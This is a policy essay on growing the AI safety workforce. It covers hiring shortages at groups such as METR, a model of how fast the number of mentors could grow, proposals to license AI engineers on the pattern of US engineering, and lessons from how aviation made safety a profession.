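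80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that only around 300 people will complete fellowships for non-research work in 2026, compared with about 2,000 for research. It also reports that IAPS, a policy research group, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship while hearing from only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run it. Kairos and Constellation say this is common, and that adverts for non-research posts often draw hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements. They had a reason to stress the problem, because they were launching a training programme for non-research staff, but the IAPS case is consistent with their claim.

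Incentives in AI safety discourage researchers from managing and mentoring others. In most industries, a good engineer gains pay and standing by becoming a manager, but in AI safety the technical roles usually pay more and carry more prestige. A researcher who spends a year helping others finish their papers also publishes fewer of her own.

### METR's empty desks

METR is the clearest case of an organisation that has money but too few staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in mid-2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). At the time METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. Ignoring all other costs, that would pay 35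 people $400,000 a year each for five years.

In *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a longer account of the interview on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Barnes says that METR would ideally be many times its present size. Neev Parikh, one of her researchers, says that the shortage already limits how many questions they can study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

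METR promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, so low pay is not the obvious explanation. An earlier METR advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. But METR is a non-profit and has no shares to give, so anyone who joins from a frontier developer gives up the chance of more company stock. METR also refuses money from frontier developers and their employees, which protects its independence, though it accepts computing power from them.

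According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, expects more researchers to come from companies if governments introduce clear regulation, and thinks the field could then grow very quickly. Such recruitment may happen, but it would mostly move trained people from one employer to another. METR already draws on a small pool. In an online discussion of its hiring, someone at METR wrote that they kept track of whether they were pulling people away from other good work, and did not want to do so. A commenter disagreed, saying they recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years and would probably have been working on a related project otherwise.

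Those four to eight years are weak evidence, because a commenter will tend to recognise the people who have been around longest. Still, they suggest that training the kind of researcher METR wants takes longer than the fellowships last.

Another possibility is that METR's standards are very high. McAleese put its full-time staff at 31 in September 2025, so it had grown by roughly 13% in just under a year, while fellowships were producing hundreds of researchers. A small organisation whose findings may affect a model's release has good reason to be selective. Without knowing whom METR rejected, outsiders can't tell how much of the shortage is due to a lack of able people and how much to METR's standards.

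### Recruits from other fields

The obvious shortcut is to hire people who are already senior in another field. For a 2026 study, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join AI safety or had recently done so, and to 7 people who run organisations or match candidates with employers. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in technology, law, government, healthcare and other areas. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

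One organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects post. If each took four hours, which the interviewers assume is typical, the candidates together spent about 2,700 hours applying, well over a year of full-time work. A candidate for another post, managing a small team, went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours.

Employers and candidates also had trouble understanding each other. Three organisations said they found it hard to assess credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that were meant to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as asking which events a candidate had attended. A public-health official with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that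 former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although her work had largely been making quick decisions with too little information.

Some employers are probably turning away excellent people. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. But at another organisation, people with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did well by showing thoroughness and independent judgement. Employers also complained of CVs that matched the advert too exactly to be genuine.

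The study has serious limits. Most of the job-seekers came forward after reading the interviewers' previous article about problems in the hiring process, so people with complaints were more likely to take part. The interviewers did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, spoke to only seven people on the hiring side, and did not follow anyone over time. The interviews are good evidence that these difficulties exist, but they can't show how common they are or whether the rejected candidates would have done the jobs well.

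Experience shortens training more for some jobs than for others. A finance director or an employment lawyer can start almost at once, and organisations commonly hire them from outside the field. Security engineers also bring most of the skills they need, and they are in high demand. In a recent analysis of one large job board, nearly half the vacancies at AI companies required information-security skills. Larkin lists a paid fellowship, M3, for senior security professionals, and an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Programmes of that length suit people who already know how to investigate a failure or run a team but need to learn how AI systems differ from the ones they know.

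An experienced safety engineer knows how to argue that a system is safe enough and how to stand up to a manager who wants to ship it, skills that a 24-year-old machine-learning graduate usually lacks. But the engineer would still have to learn machine learning, which could easily take a year or two. She might become a useful auditor long before she could supervise original alignment research.

One interviewee suggested borrowing from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject sat a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem and communicate. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has many small employers instead of one large one, so the employers would first have to agree to trust each other's assessment. Even if only two or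 three fellowships shared a first-round test, candidates would save some time.

### How fast could the number of mentors grow?

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of training matters. Suppose that each mentor trains two people a year and that 80% of them stay in the field, as MATS reports for its own alumni. A quarter of those who stay eventually become mentors, and 5% of existing mentors leave each year. Apart from the 80%, the figures are illustrative assumptions.

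Each mentor then produces 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 future mentors a year. If it takes four years after training to become a mentor, the number of mentors *M* next year is

*M*(*t* + 1) = 0.95 × *M*(*t*) + 0.4 × *M*(*t* − 4).

The first term is the mentors who remain. The second is the former trainees who are now ready, and it depends on how many mentors there were four years earlier. Once growth settles down to a constant annual rate *g*, the rate must satisfy

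1 + *g* = 0.95 + 0.4 / (1 + *g*)^4,

which gives *g* of about 17%. If people became mentors after two years, the exponent would be 2 and growth would be about 22%. The table shows these two cases and three variations on the first.

| Assumptions | Annual growth | Mentors in 2040, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years to become a mentor | 17% | 9 times as many |
| Two years to become a mentor | 22% | 16 times as many |
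| Four years, but each mentor trains three people a year | 22% | 16 times as many |
| Four years, but only one in eight of those who stay becomes a mentor | 9% | 3 times as many |
| Four years, plus outside recruits equal to 5% of mentors each year | 20% | 12 times as many |

Giving each mentor a third trainee helps as much as halving the time it takes to become a mentor, but only if trainees learn just as much from a busier mentor. If the share of trainees who become mentors fell from a quarter to a sixth, three trainees per mentor would produce no more new mentors than two. Persuading more good researchers to mentor avoids this problem, but current incentives discourage it.

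The outside recruits in the last row would have to be ready to mentor when they arrive. In a field with 200 mentors, 5% means ten people in the first year. That sounds feasible, but the interviews suggest that organisations would have to get much better at recognising such people.

McAleese's fitted growth rate for the technical field, 21% a year, lies between the two main cases, so sustaining it would take fairly quick promotion or steady outside hiring. The calculation assumes that employers have a job for everyone who stays, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the number of mentors has already been growing at the same rate for several years. If the field acquired most of its mentors only recently, growth will be slower for the first few years because few of their trainees will be ready.

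The delay also limits how many generations of mentors the field can produce by 2040. If training takes a year and becoming a mentor takes another four, a person who starts in 2026 can take on trainees in 2031, and those trainees can take on their own in 2036. People who start after 2035 will not be mentors by 2040.

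## Could AI safety work be licensed as engineering is?

To get a licence, engineers in the United States pass an exam, practise under supervision for several years, and then pass a second exam. AI safety has no comparable training route. The licence also gives engineers some power to stop a dangerous design, and several lawyers and computer scientists have proposed the same arrangement for AI. But most American engineers never get a licence, and when the authorities introduced a licensing exam for software engineers, almost nobody took it.

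### How an American engineer qualifies

Every state has its own licensing law and board, but the usual route is similar across states. A candidate earns an accredited bachelor's degree in engineering. Around graduation, she takes the Fundamentals of Engineering exam and becomes an engineer-in-training if she passes, according to *PE Certification* (2025), a guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' association. She then needs about four years of supervised work and must pass a second exam, on practice in her specialty. People without an accredited degree must meet the boards' education standards, according to Florida State University's *Professional Engineer Licensure*.

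The state boards' national council, NCEES, runs both exams. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that 57,902 people took the first and 29,838 took the second in the year to September 2025. The results for each specialty imply that about 64% of first-time candidates passed the first exam and 65% the second. Only about 44% of repeat candidates passed the second exam. Some states license structural engineers separately, using a much harder test. Only 13% of first-time candidates passed its in-depth section on vertical loads in buildings.

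A licence mainly gives an engineer the right to sign plans. According to EC&M, an electrical trade magazine, only licensed professional engineers may sign and seal engineering plans and submit them to a public authority for approval. If a team of twenty designs a bridge for a city, most of them may be unlicensed, but one licensed engineer has to be in "responsible charge", which means directing the work and answering for it.

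### Why most engineers have no licence

Engineers who work for manufacturers or utilities can usually do engineering without a licence, under the industrial exemption. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licence holders, says such exemptions exist to varying degrees in 53 states and territories. It also says that about 28% of 1.8 million working engineers are licensed. An older chart from the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at 20.9% for a wider group that includes architects.

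Exam figures show that civil engineers need a licence more often than computer engineers do. About 61% of the people who took the second exam for the first time in 2025 were civil engineers, whose designs mostly go to public authorities. Only 21 people took the computer engineering paper for the first time.

The exemption has been disputed for decades. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for abolishing it because exempt engineers don't have the same legal and ethical duties as licensed ones. The state boards voted 60 to 5 in 2011 to tighten their model law, according to an NSPE report that lacajun copied into *NCEES*, a thread on an engineers' forum. The new text would put licensed engineers in charge of designing products and machines that affect public safety, as well as buildings. But a model law has no force until a state adopts it. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014),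 supported the exemption, partly because the boards had differing rules on continuing education. It said it would reconsider if the boards made it easier for engineers to practise across state lines.

This matters for AI because a researcher at a frontier developer, like an engineer at a car manufacturer, is employed by a company that sells a product. A faithful copy of American engineering law would therefore exempt most of the people the AI proposals are meant to cover.

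### From Wyoming to New London

The first state law licensing engineers was a response to poor maps, not a disaster. NSPE's *Professional Regulation* recounts that Clarence Johnston became Wyoming's state engineer in 1903 and found unqualified people drawing the maps that landowners needed to claim water for irrigation. The maps were so inaccurate that his staff struggled to supervise the water supply. He and several colleagues wrote a bill requiring engineers and surveyors to register, and the state passed it in 1907. ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* reports that he later saw a change in the character of the maps, which is encouraging, though he was judging his own reform.

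Forty years passed before every state had a law.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1907 | Wyoming passes the first law |
| 1920 | State boards form the council that became NCEES |
| 1932 | The council adopts a model law, by which time 29 states and Puerto Rico have boards |
| 1947 | Montana becomes the last state to pass a law |
| 1965–66 | The council introduces uniform national exams |
| 1984 | All boards offer both exams |

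Seventeen states passed licensing laws between 1935 and 1940, and the NSPE credits its own members with part of this rapid spread. One of those states, Texas, acted after an explosion.

On 18 March 1937, gas exploded under a school in New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, the school board had cancelled its gas contract to save money and had tapped a gasoline company's pipeline instead. The gas had no smell. NOAA, a US government science agency, says it leaked from a faulty pipe connection into a closed space beneath the building and ignited when a maintenance worker switched on an electric sander.

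According to SNAC's archive record *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, many people blamed the explosion at least partly on poor engineering and pressed for a law. The public in Texas had no way to tell which engineers were qualified. *The Texas Engineering License* (2013) records that the legislature passed a licensing act as emergency legislation and that the governor signed it on 28 May, ten weeks after the explosion.

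It's less clear that the act addressed the cause. A competent engineer might have noticed the bad connection, but the school board had decided to tap the pipeline. Texas also made companies add a strong smell to gas for commercial and industrial use, which would warn people of a leak no matter who had fitted the pipes. The second law looks like the better response to this accident.

The legislature also loosened the licensing act in 1965, when it exempted employees of private industry at industry's request, according to the history published by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Texas didn't require exams until 1992, and until then the board judged applicants on their education and experience.

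A disaster involving AI might also produce a law within weeks. But Texas could copy a licensing system that most states already had, and no comparable system exists for AI. A legislature in a hurry would have to decide who needed a licence and what they should know, and it might well decide badly.

### When the employer disagrees

Licensed engineers have what the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) calls "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". If an employer or client overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the society's code of ethics requires her to notify them and any other appropriate authority. The code binds only the society's members, but state boards can enforce their own rules of conduct.

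Suppose a licensed engineer concludes that the beams in a bridge design are too weak, but her manager wants to send the drawings to the city. She can refuse to seal them. The city won't approve unsealed drawings, so the manager must either fix the beams or find another licensed engineer willing to sign. That engineer would be risking his own licence, and he can check her calculations before he decides. The Texas engineering board can suspend or revoke a licence for any violation of the state's engineering act, and it can investigate anonymous complaints.

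A seal does not guarantee that a licensed engineer keeps her job. American employers can often dismiss someone without giving a reason, and it may be hard to prove that the reason was a safety complaint. Engineers exempt from licensing are worse off, since nobody needs their signature. Elden argues in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that they have too little protection to carry the duty the profession expects of them.

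So the engineer's power to block a design depends as much on the city's refusal to accept unsealed drawings as on her own integrity. If the city accepted them, her manager could submit the drawings despite her objection. A safety researcher who objects to the release of an AI model is usually in that weaker position. Even if she is right and her colleagues agree with her, a code of ethics alone wouldn't stop the release.

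### Why software engineering did not follow

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The two main computing associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, had been working together to make software engineering a profession, but they disagreed over licensing, and the ACM withdrew around 2000. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, reports that the ACM considered licensing "premature" and unlikely to make software better or more reliable.

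The underlying dispute was whether software engineering had a body of knowledge that an exam could test. Supporters of licensing thought they could write down the accepted methods for specifying, designing and testing software, and began doing so. Opponents doubted that someone who knew those methods would reliably produce safe software. An engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear and make the beam thicker to allow for error. Software has no obvious equivalent, and changing one line of a large program can make it fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

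The supporters went ahead with a consortium of the NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board, which began promoting licensing with NCEES in 2007 and had an exam ready by 2013. After five annual sittings, only 81 people had taken it, according to NCEES, which announced in 2018 that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. That figure appears to leave out the last two sittings, though it is often quoted as the final total. The boards approved 17 of the 19 people who registered for the 2018 sitting, so the final total was probably a little over 100.

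NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the exam with others that NCEES held once a year. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, said it was hard to get people to take the exam if licensing boards weren't regulating software engineers.

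Another obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had never studied for, according to IEEE-USA InSight. But people often learn unfamiliar material when their living depends on it, so Hadley's reasons seem more important: little interest outside Texas, generous exemptions even within it, and weak enforcement.

The episode shows that an exam can fail even if its content is sound, because hardly anyone will take it unless employers or public authorities ask for it. It doesn't settle the argument about knowledge. A committee wrote an exam, so experts could agree on some questions and answers, but there were too few candidates to learn whether those who passed went on to write safer software.

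A licensing exam can survive with few candidates and volunteers. In 2025, 15 people took the nuclear engineering exam, counting repeat candidates, and about a dozen volunteers attended each of the two meetings held to maintain it. NCEES can sustain such an exam because it spreads the cost of running exams across many specialties. A stand-alone AI safety exam would have no other exams to share those costs.

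Every Canadian province and territory instead reserves the title of software engineer for licensed engineers, but each regulates the work differently, and the regulators' national body has found the work hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. An unlicensed Canadian can call herself a developer and write much the same code. People would surely get around a protected title like "AI safety engineer" in the same way.

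### The proposals for AI

In the broadest proposal, *Setting a Higher Bar*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2023) would require a licence to build commercial AI, under a system modelled on medicine. A licensing body of AI engineers would set the qualifications and write a code of conduct and technical guidelines. It could fine engineers or take away their licences, and people harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, a blog post about Sharma's law journal article on the idea, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that he could see the appeal of licensing, but that it had never seemed feasible to him.

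In Britain, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman made a similar case in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They would define an AI professional as anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", whatever their job title or degree. Their model is British financial services, where regulators approve people according to the function they perform.

According to Hadley's summary, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt proposes that licensing could begin with a smaller group, the developers of high-risk or public-sector systems such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that governments license people who provide a public service but not the people who build machines to replace them. Yet *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) also gives some of the best reasons to expect problems with licensing, because it explains why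 AI development lacks the features that make medical ethics work.

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) makes the proposal closest to the engineer's seal. It would create a legally protected role, provisionally called the AI Architect. Only an architect could sign off certain systems, and most programmers would need no licence. Architects would check the data, oversee major changes and explain the system to the people it affected. They would have to carry insurance, and a court could strike them off the register for serious misconduct.

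| Proposal | Who needs a licence | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Everyone who builds commercial AI | Licensing boards and malpractice suits |
| Turner and Goodman | Everyone paid to develop AI systems | Rules for individuals alongside rules for firms |
| Mittelstadt | Developers of high-risk or public-sector systems | Licensing or certification in those areas first |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The person who signs off a system | Statute, compulsory insurance and striking off |

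All four proposals are about AI developers in general. They deal mostly with biased, opaque or carelessly built systems, and less with the severe harms that AI safety researchers focus on. This makes some difference to how sound the proposals are.

### Is there enough settled knowledge?

The doubts about whether software engineering had a body of knowledge that an exam could test apply more strongly to AI. Nobody knows how to prove a new model safe, so no profession can test people on how to do it. A commenter under Schneier's post added that licensing suits slow-moving fields, because in fast-moving ones the exam tests skills that people no longer use.

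Sharma replies that medicine and law are also partly arts, yet both have enforceable standards. Standards begin as crude rules against the worst practices and are refined with experience. She thinks the AI field already has enough to begin setting standards, since some people build models without understanding the statistics involved, and researchers have methods for detecting bias and for attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

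The history of engineering supports her more than one might expect, because licensing came before good exams. By 1950 every state had some form of licensing, but the exams were poor. The NSPE describes some questions that anyone trained in logic could answer, and others that only tested whether candidates had memorised equations. However, engineers in 1950 did know how to build a bridge that stayed up, even if the exams tested that knowledge badly.

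Keeping the exam current is a harder problem. The software exam took six years from the start of the campaign to the first sitting. NCEES is now developing a new exam in plumbing, a settled subject, and will first offer it in October 2028. A similar timetable for AI would leave examiners testing knowledge of models that companies had already replaced. They could partly avoid this by testing skills that last, such as designing an experiment or noticing that a result is too good to be true. But those skills are the hardest to test with multiple-choice questions, which engineering exams now use.

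A minimum standard therefore seems feasible. Meeting it would show that someone wasn't incompetent, which is useful, but not that her judgement about a dangerous model was right.

### Who answers for a team's work?

Large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt points out that often no single member understands the whole system or can predict what it will do. Investigators can rarely trace a failure to one person, and even then, that person may only have been doing what the company wanted. In medicine, the patient's interests usually come first, but AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders.

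Sharma argues that a licence would let AI engineers refuse to skip a safety check, much as surgeons can refuse to commit malpractice even though hospital managers control the budget. Executives usually lack the expertise to overrule an engineer on technical grounds, and a company that forced her to break professional standards would become easier to sue. Turner and Goodman would regulate companies and their products as well as individual engineers.

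NiFhaolain and colleagues go further and would make it unlawful to dismiss an architect for doing her professional duty. They compare her to a solicitor whose only client is her employer. In England and Wales, such a solicitor must put the public interest first when it conflicts with her client's. That protection from dismissal is more than an American engineer's seal gives her, and it would provide some of the protected independence that a mature AI safety profession needs.

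Large teams also build bridges, so teamwork alone doesn't rule out licensing. One engineer can answer for the work of twenty because she can check it against known rules. Nobody can yet check a frontier model that way. A licensed AI engineer could check whether her colleagues had followed the testing plan, but she couldn't work through the model's behaviour as a bridge engineer works through load calculations. If the law made her answer for that behaviour anyway, careful people would refuse the job, and companies might give it to someone who would sign anything.

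Insurance wouldn't solve this either, because no individual's policy could pay for a catastrophe. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice cover, as hospitals do, and it would help people who suffer ordinary losses. For catastrophic harm, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible.

### Would the leading companies control it?

Members of a profession often gain from keeping others out. Several commenters on Schneier's blog said that licensing AI engineers would create a closed shop, and Sharma concedes that barriers to entry are one shortcoming of licensing.

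She nevertheless argues that licensing people is safer than licensing companies or products. A company licence tends to protect the firms that already have one. A personal licence belongs to the engineer, who could leave a large company, start a rival and show the licence to investors. Professional rules could also oblige engineers to share knowledge about serious risks, much as the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain.

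This is a fair point about ordinary AI products, for which many firms compete. It is weaker for frontier models, because a licence doesn't provide the computing power needed to train one. Also, most of the people best qualified to write the standards would work for frontier developers. Sharma would let the licensing body decide what counts as "AI engineering", so its members could widen or narrow their own monopoly.

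In 1981 the Texas legislature let the state's engineering board make rules restricting competitive bidding, which is hard to see as a safety measure. It also added three members of the public to the board. Across the country, members of the public now hold 97 of the 623 seats on engineering and surveying boards, or about one in six. Texan engineers and architects also had a long dispute over who could design buildings, which the legislature didn't resolve until 2011.

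Yet the largest gap in engineering licensing, the 1965 exemption, came from employers who wanted fewer licensed engineers. Frontier AI developers might use a strict licence to keep out smaller rivals, but the greater danger may be that they lobby, as Texan industry did, for an exemption that keeps the scheme from constraining them.

### What licensing does to pay, supply and quality

About 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows* reports that about 24% of people in work held a licence or certificate in 2018, compared with 12% of the unemployed.

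Despite the article's title, its figures don't show that the credentials caused the difference. Many licence holders are doctors, nurses or lawyers, who would probably earn more than average anyway because of their education. A better method is to compare the same occupation in states that license it and states that don't. Economists who have done this have generally found that licensing raises pay and keeps some people out of the occupation. The evidence that it improves quality is mixed and often weak.

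The relevance of this research to AI safety is debatable. Much of it covers work such as hairdressing, teaching or nursing, where a bad practitioner harms a few people at a time and researchers can count complaints or compare results. Licensing in AI safety would aim to prevent rare and severe failures. Researchers could follow an occupation for twenty years without observing one, whether or not the licence worked.

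Proponents of licensing have offered little evidence for it. NiFhaolain and colleagues found 229 regulated professions in Ireland. The 69 that must carry professional insurance all do work that can damage people's health, safety or rights, as AI systems can. But this pattern only shows where governments choose to regulate. The researchers also treat the long survival of licensed professions as a sign that licensing works, though a cartel might survive just as long. More usefully, they suggest introducing architects gradually and comparing projects that have one with projects that don't.

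Turner and Goodman answer worries about growth by saying that a trusted workforce would make customers more willing to adopt AI. That may be true of hospitals or banks buying a product, but it doesn't help METR, which can't fill its research jobs even at very high salaries. If METR could hire only licence holders, it would have fewer candidates, at least for the first several years.

Engineering shows that a profession can grow under licensing. The number of licensed engineers living in the state that licensed them rose from about 134,000 in 1950 to 538,000 in 2025, or 1.9% a year. It grew by about 9% a year between 1937 and 1950, but many of the newly licensed were already working as engineers when their state passed a licensing law. Even 9% is less than half the growth rate McAleese estimates for the technical AI safety field.

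A narrow licence would restrict entry far less than a broad one. If the evaluation workforce grows slowly, to about 420 people by 2040, and one licensed person can take charge of the work of ten, the field would need only 42 licence holders. Everyone else could join as freely as they do now. The drawback is that so few people would probably have to take an exam run by an existing profession.

### Which tasks resemble signing off a bridge?

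A bridge engineer signs a design for a particular site. Another engineer can check her work against a published standard, and a public authority will refuse the design without her seal. Most AI safety work has none of these features. Alignment research produces ideas, which other researchers can test, and a licence would only make it harder for outsiders to contribute. Someone who drafts legislation advises the minister or parliament that makes the decision.

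Day-to-day programming at a frontier developer is also a poor fit for licensing, because thousands of small changes go into a model and few are dangerous by themselves. Sharma's broad licence would cover the people who make these changes, but at great cost, and it would not settle who has the authority to stop a release.

Assessing the security of model weights comes closer to work that could be licensed as engineering is. An assessor can check who has access to the weights, try to steal them, and compare the company's defences with a written standard. Cybersecurity specialists already do similar work, so this task might need an extra exam for an existing credential more than a new profession.

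The AI safety work best suited to engineering-style licensing is the report that an independent evaluator or auditor writes before a model's release. It concerns one version of one model, it supports a specific decision, and a named person could take responsible charge of it. Hadley was pessimistic about licensing developers, but she ranked audits before release among the policies likely to have the most effect, and thought that certifying or licensing auditors might help standardise their expertise. She warned that many of the tools and methods auditors would need did not yet exist.

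The evaluator could reasonably certify that her team had tested the version due for release, that it had enough access and time, that the tests met the current standard, and that the report disclosed every serious doubt. She could not honestly certify that the model was safe. A bridge engineer's seal likewise certifies that the design meets the standard, not that the bridge will never fall. But bridge standards rest on long experience of which bridges fell, while the evaluator's standard would rest on a few years of tests.

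For the most dangerous AI systems, the evaluator would need to sign before the company began using the system internally. A city reviews a building's drawings before construction starts, but an AI company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A signature required only at release would come too late to prevent harm during those months.

Above all, someone would have to refuse models that lack a licensed engineer's signature. The licensing exam for software engineers never had a customer who did this. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest starting with government procurement, which wouldn't require a ban on unlicensed work. A government could decline to buy any high-risk system that lacked a qualified person's signature, which would give companies that wanted the contracts a reason to employ such people.

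## What does aviation show about making safety a profession?

Several professions keep airliners from crashing. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers hold personal licences, much as professional engineers do. Certification engineers (who check aircraft designs), accident investigators and airline safety managers don't need a licence, yet they do most of the work of finding out what could go wrong, what did go wrong and what to change. Of all these jobs, theirs most resemble AI safety work.

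### Six linked occupations

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, issues licences and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't make rules.

| Occupation | Usual way to qualify | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | About 1,500 hours of flying, a written exam, a flight test and regular medicals | The airline, and the FAA, which can suspend the licence |
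| Mechanic | An approved school or about 30 months' practical experience, then written, oral and practical tests | The airline or repair shop, and the FAA |
| Air traffic controller | The FAA's academy, then supervised training at a particular tower or centre, often for one to three years | The FAA, as employer |
| Certification engineer | An engineering degree and experience | The FAA, the manufacturer, or both |
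| Accident investigator | Experience as an engineer, pilot or other specialist, then in-house training | The NTSB |
| Airline safety manager | Relevant training and experience | A senior executive of the airline |

Licensed aviation workers can stop a flight. A captain has final authority over her aircraft and may refuse to take off. An airline can't put an aeroplane back into service after a repair until an authorised person signs for the work.

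Accident investigators get their power from their employer rather than from a personal licence. An NTSB investigator can take a flight recorder from an airline because the law gives the agency that right. She couldn't do so as a private consultant, whatever her qualifications. If AI safety followed this pattern, the people who test models and investigate incidents would get their standing from the organisations that employ them, and a personal licence might come late or never.

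### Ninety years of additions

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1926 | Congress makes the Commerce Department license pilots and mechanics, certify aircraft and investigate accidents |
| 1938 | Congress creates a separate Air Safety Board, which President Roosevelt abolishes two years later |
| 1951 | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts Annex 13, its standard on accident investigation |
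| 1958 | Congress creates the FAA |
| 1967 | The NTSB opens, inside the Department of Transportation |
| 1975 | The NTSB becomes fully independent of the department |
| 1976 | NASA begins running a confidential incident reporting system |
| 2013 | ICAO adopts Annex 19, on safety management |
| 2018 | American airlines reach the deadline for having a safety management system |

Most of the steps that made aviation safety a profession were quick, although the whole process took more than ninety years, far longer than AI safety has before 2040. NASA's reporting system opened about 16 months after the crash that prompted it, and American airlines had three years to meet the FAA's rule on safety management. Much of the delay came because people didn't know what was needed until another accident exposed a gap. AI companies and governments can copy the arrangement aviation ended up with, but they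 will still have gaps of their own to discover.

Flying became much safer over the same period. In 1929, American airlines had roughly one fatal accident for every million miles they flew. Airlines now fly billions of miles a year, so the same rate today would mean thousands of fatal crashes annually. In 1959, the first passenger jets had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in the United States, although so few jets were flying that a handful of crashes could produce that figure. The rate fell below two within about a decade and was around 0.1 or lower in the 2010s. These figures are rough, and the 1929 rate is per mile rather than per departure.

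Technology, as well as institutions, made flying safer. Jet engines fail less often than piston engines, and crews gained weather radar, better simulators and devices that warn them when they are about to hit the ground. The effects of technology and institutions are hard to separate, though. Engineers invented the ground-warning device, but the FAA did not order airlines to fit it until December 1974, within weeks of an airliner flying into a ridge near Washington.

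### From a crash to a rule

Annex 13 makes preventing future accidents the only purpose of an investigation and leaves blame and liability to other proceedings. The NTSB works on the same principle. It sends a team within hours of a crash to take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions contribute specialists because few outsiders know the aircraft well enough, but they may not send lawyers, and their specialists work under an NTSB investigator. The specialists help establish the facts, and NTSB staff then do the analysis without them. The board's five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, then vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. American courts may not admit the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages.

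Witnesses have more reason to be frank with investigators who aren't trying to punish them. Perhaps more important, investigators who don't have to find a culprit can look for causes beyond the last person's mistake. Witnesses aren't fully protected, since the FAA can still act against a pilot, and in some countries prosecutors run their own investigation at the same time.

The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows why accident investigators should be independent of the regulator. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reports that the NTSB traced the accident to the FAA. The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from aeroplanes, and had failed to review its data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters. An investigator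 employed by the FAA would probably not have published that finding a year after the crash.

The NTSB can't order anybody to change anything, though. It made 50 recommendations after the collision, but the FAA, the army and the other agencies could choose whether to adopt them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The FAA has 90 days to reply to a recommendation and may decline it. If it agrees, it usually has to draft a rule, weigh the costs and benefits, publish the draft and respond to public comments, which can take years.

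Aviation sometimes takes decades to adopt a safety recommendation. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots where the surrounding traffic is (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths*, 2026). The NTSB said this equipment would have prevented the 2025 collision that killed 67 people. The Senate voted unanimously to require it, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. In April 2026, the House passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had called an earlier version of that bill "watered-down". By late July, the two chambers still hadn't agreed.

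An AI investigation board would face the same difficulty. It might explain an incident perfectly and still have to persuade a regulator to act, and the United States has no frontier AI regulator comparable to the FAA.

### Confidential reporting

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington nearly hit a ridge in Virginia after misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the FAA to require ground-warning devices.

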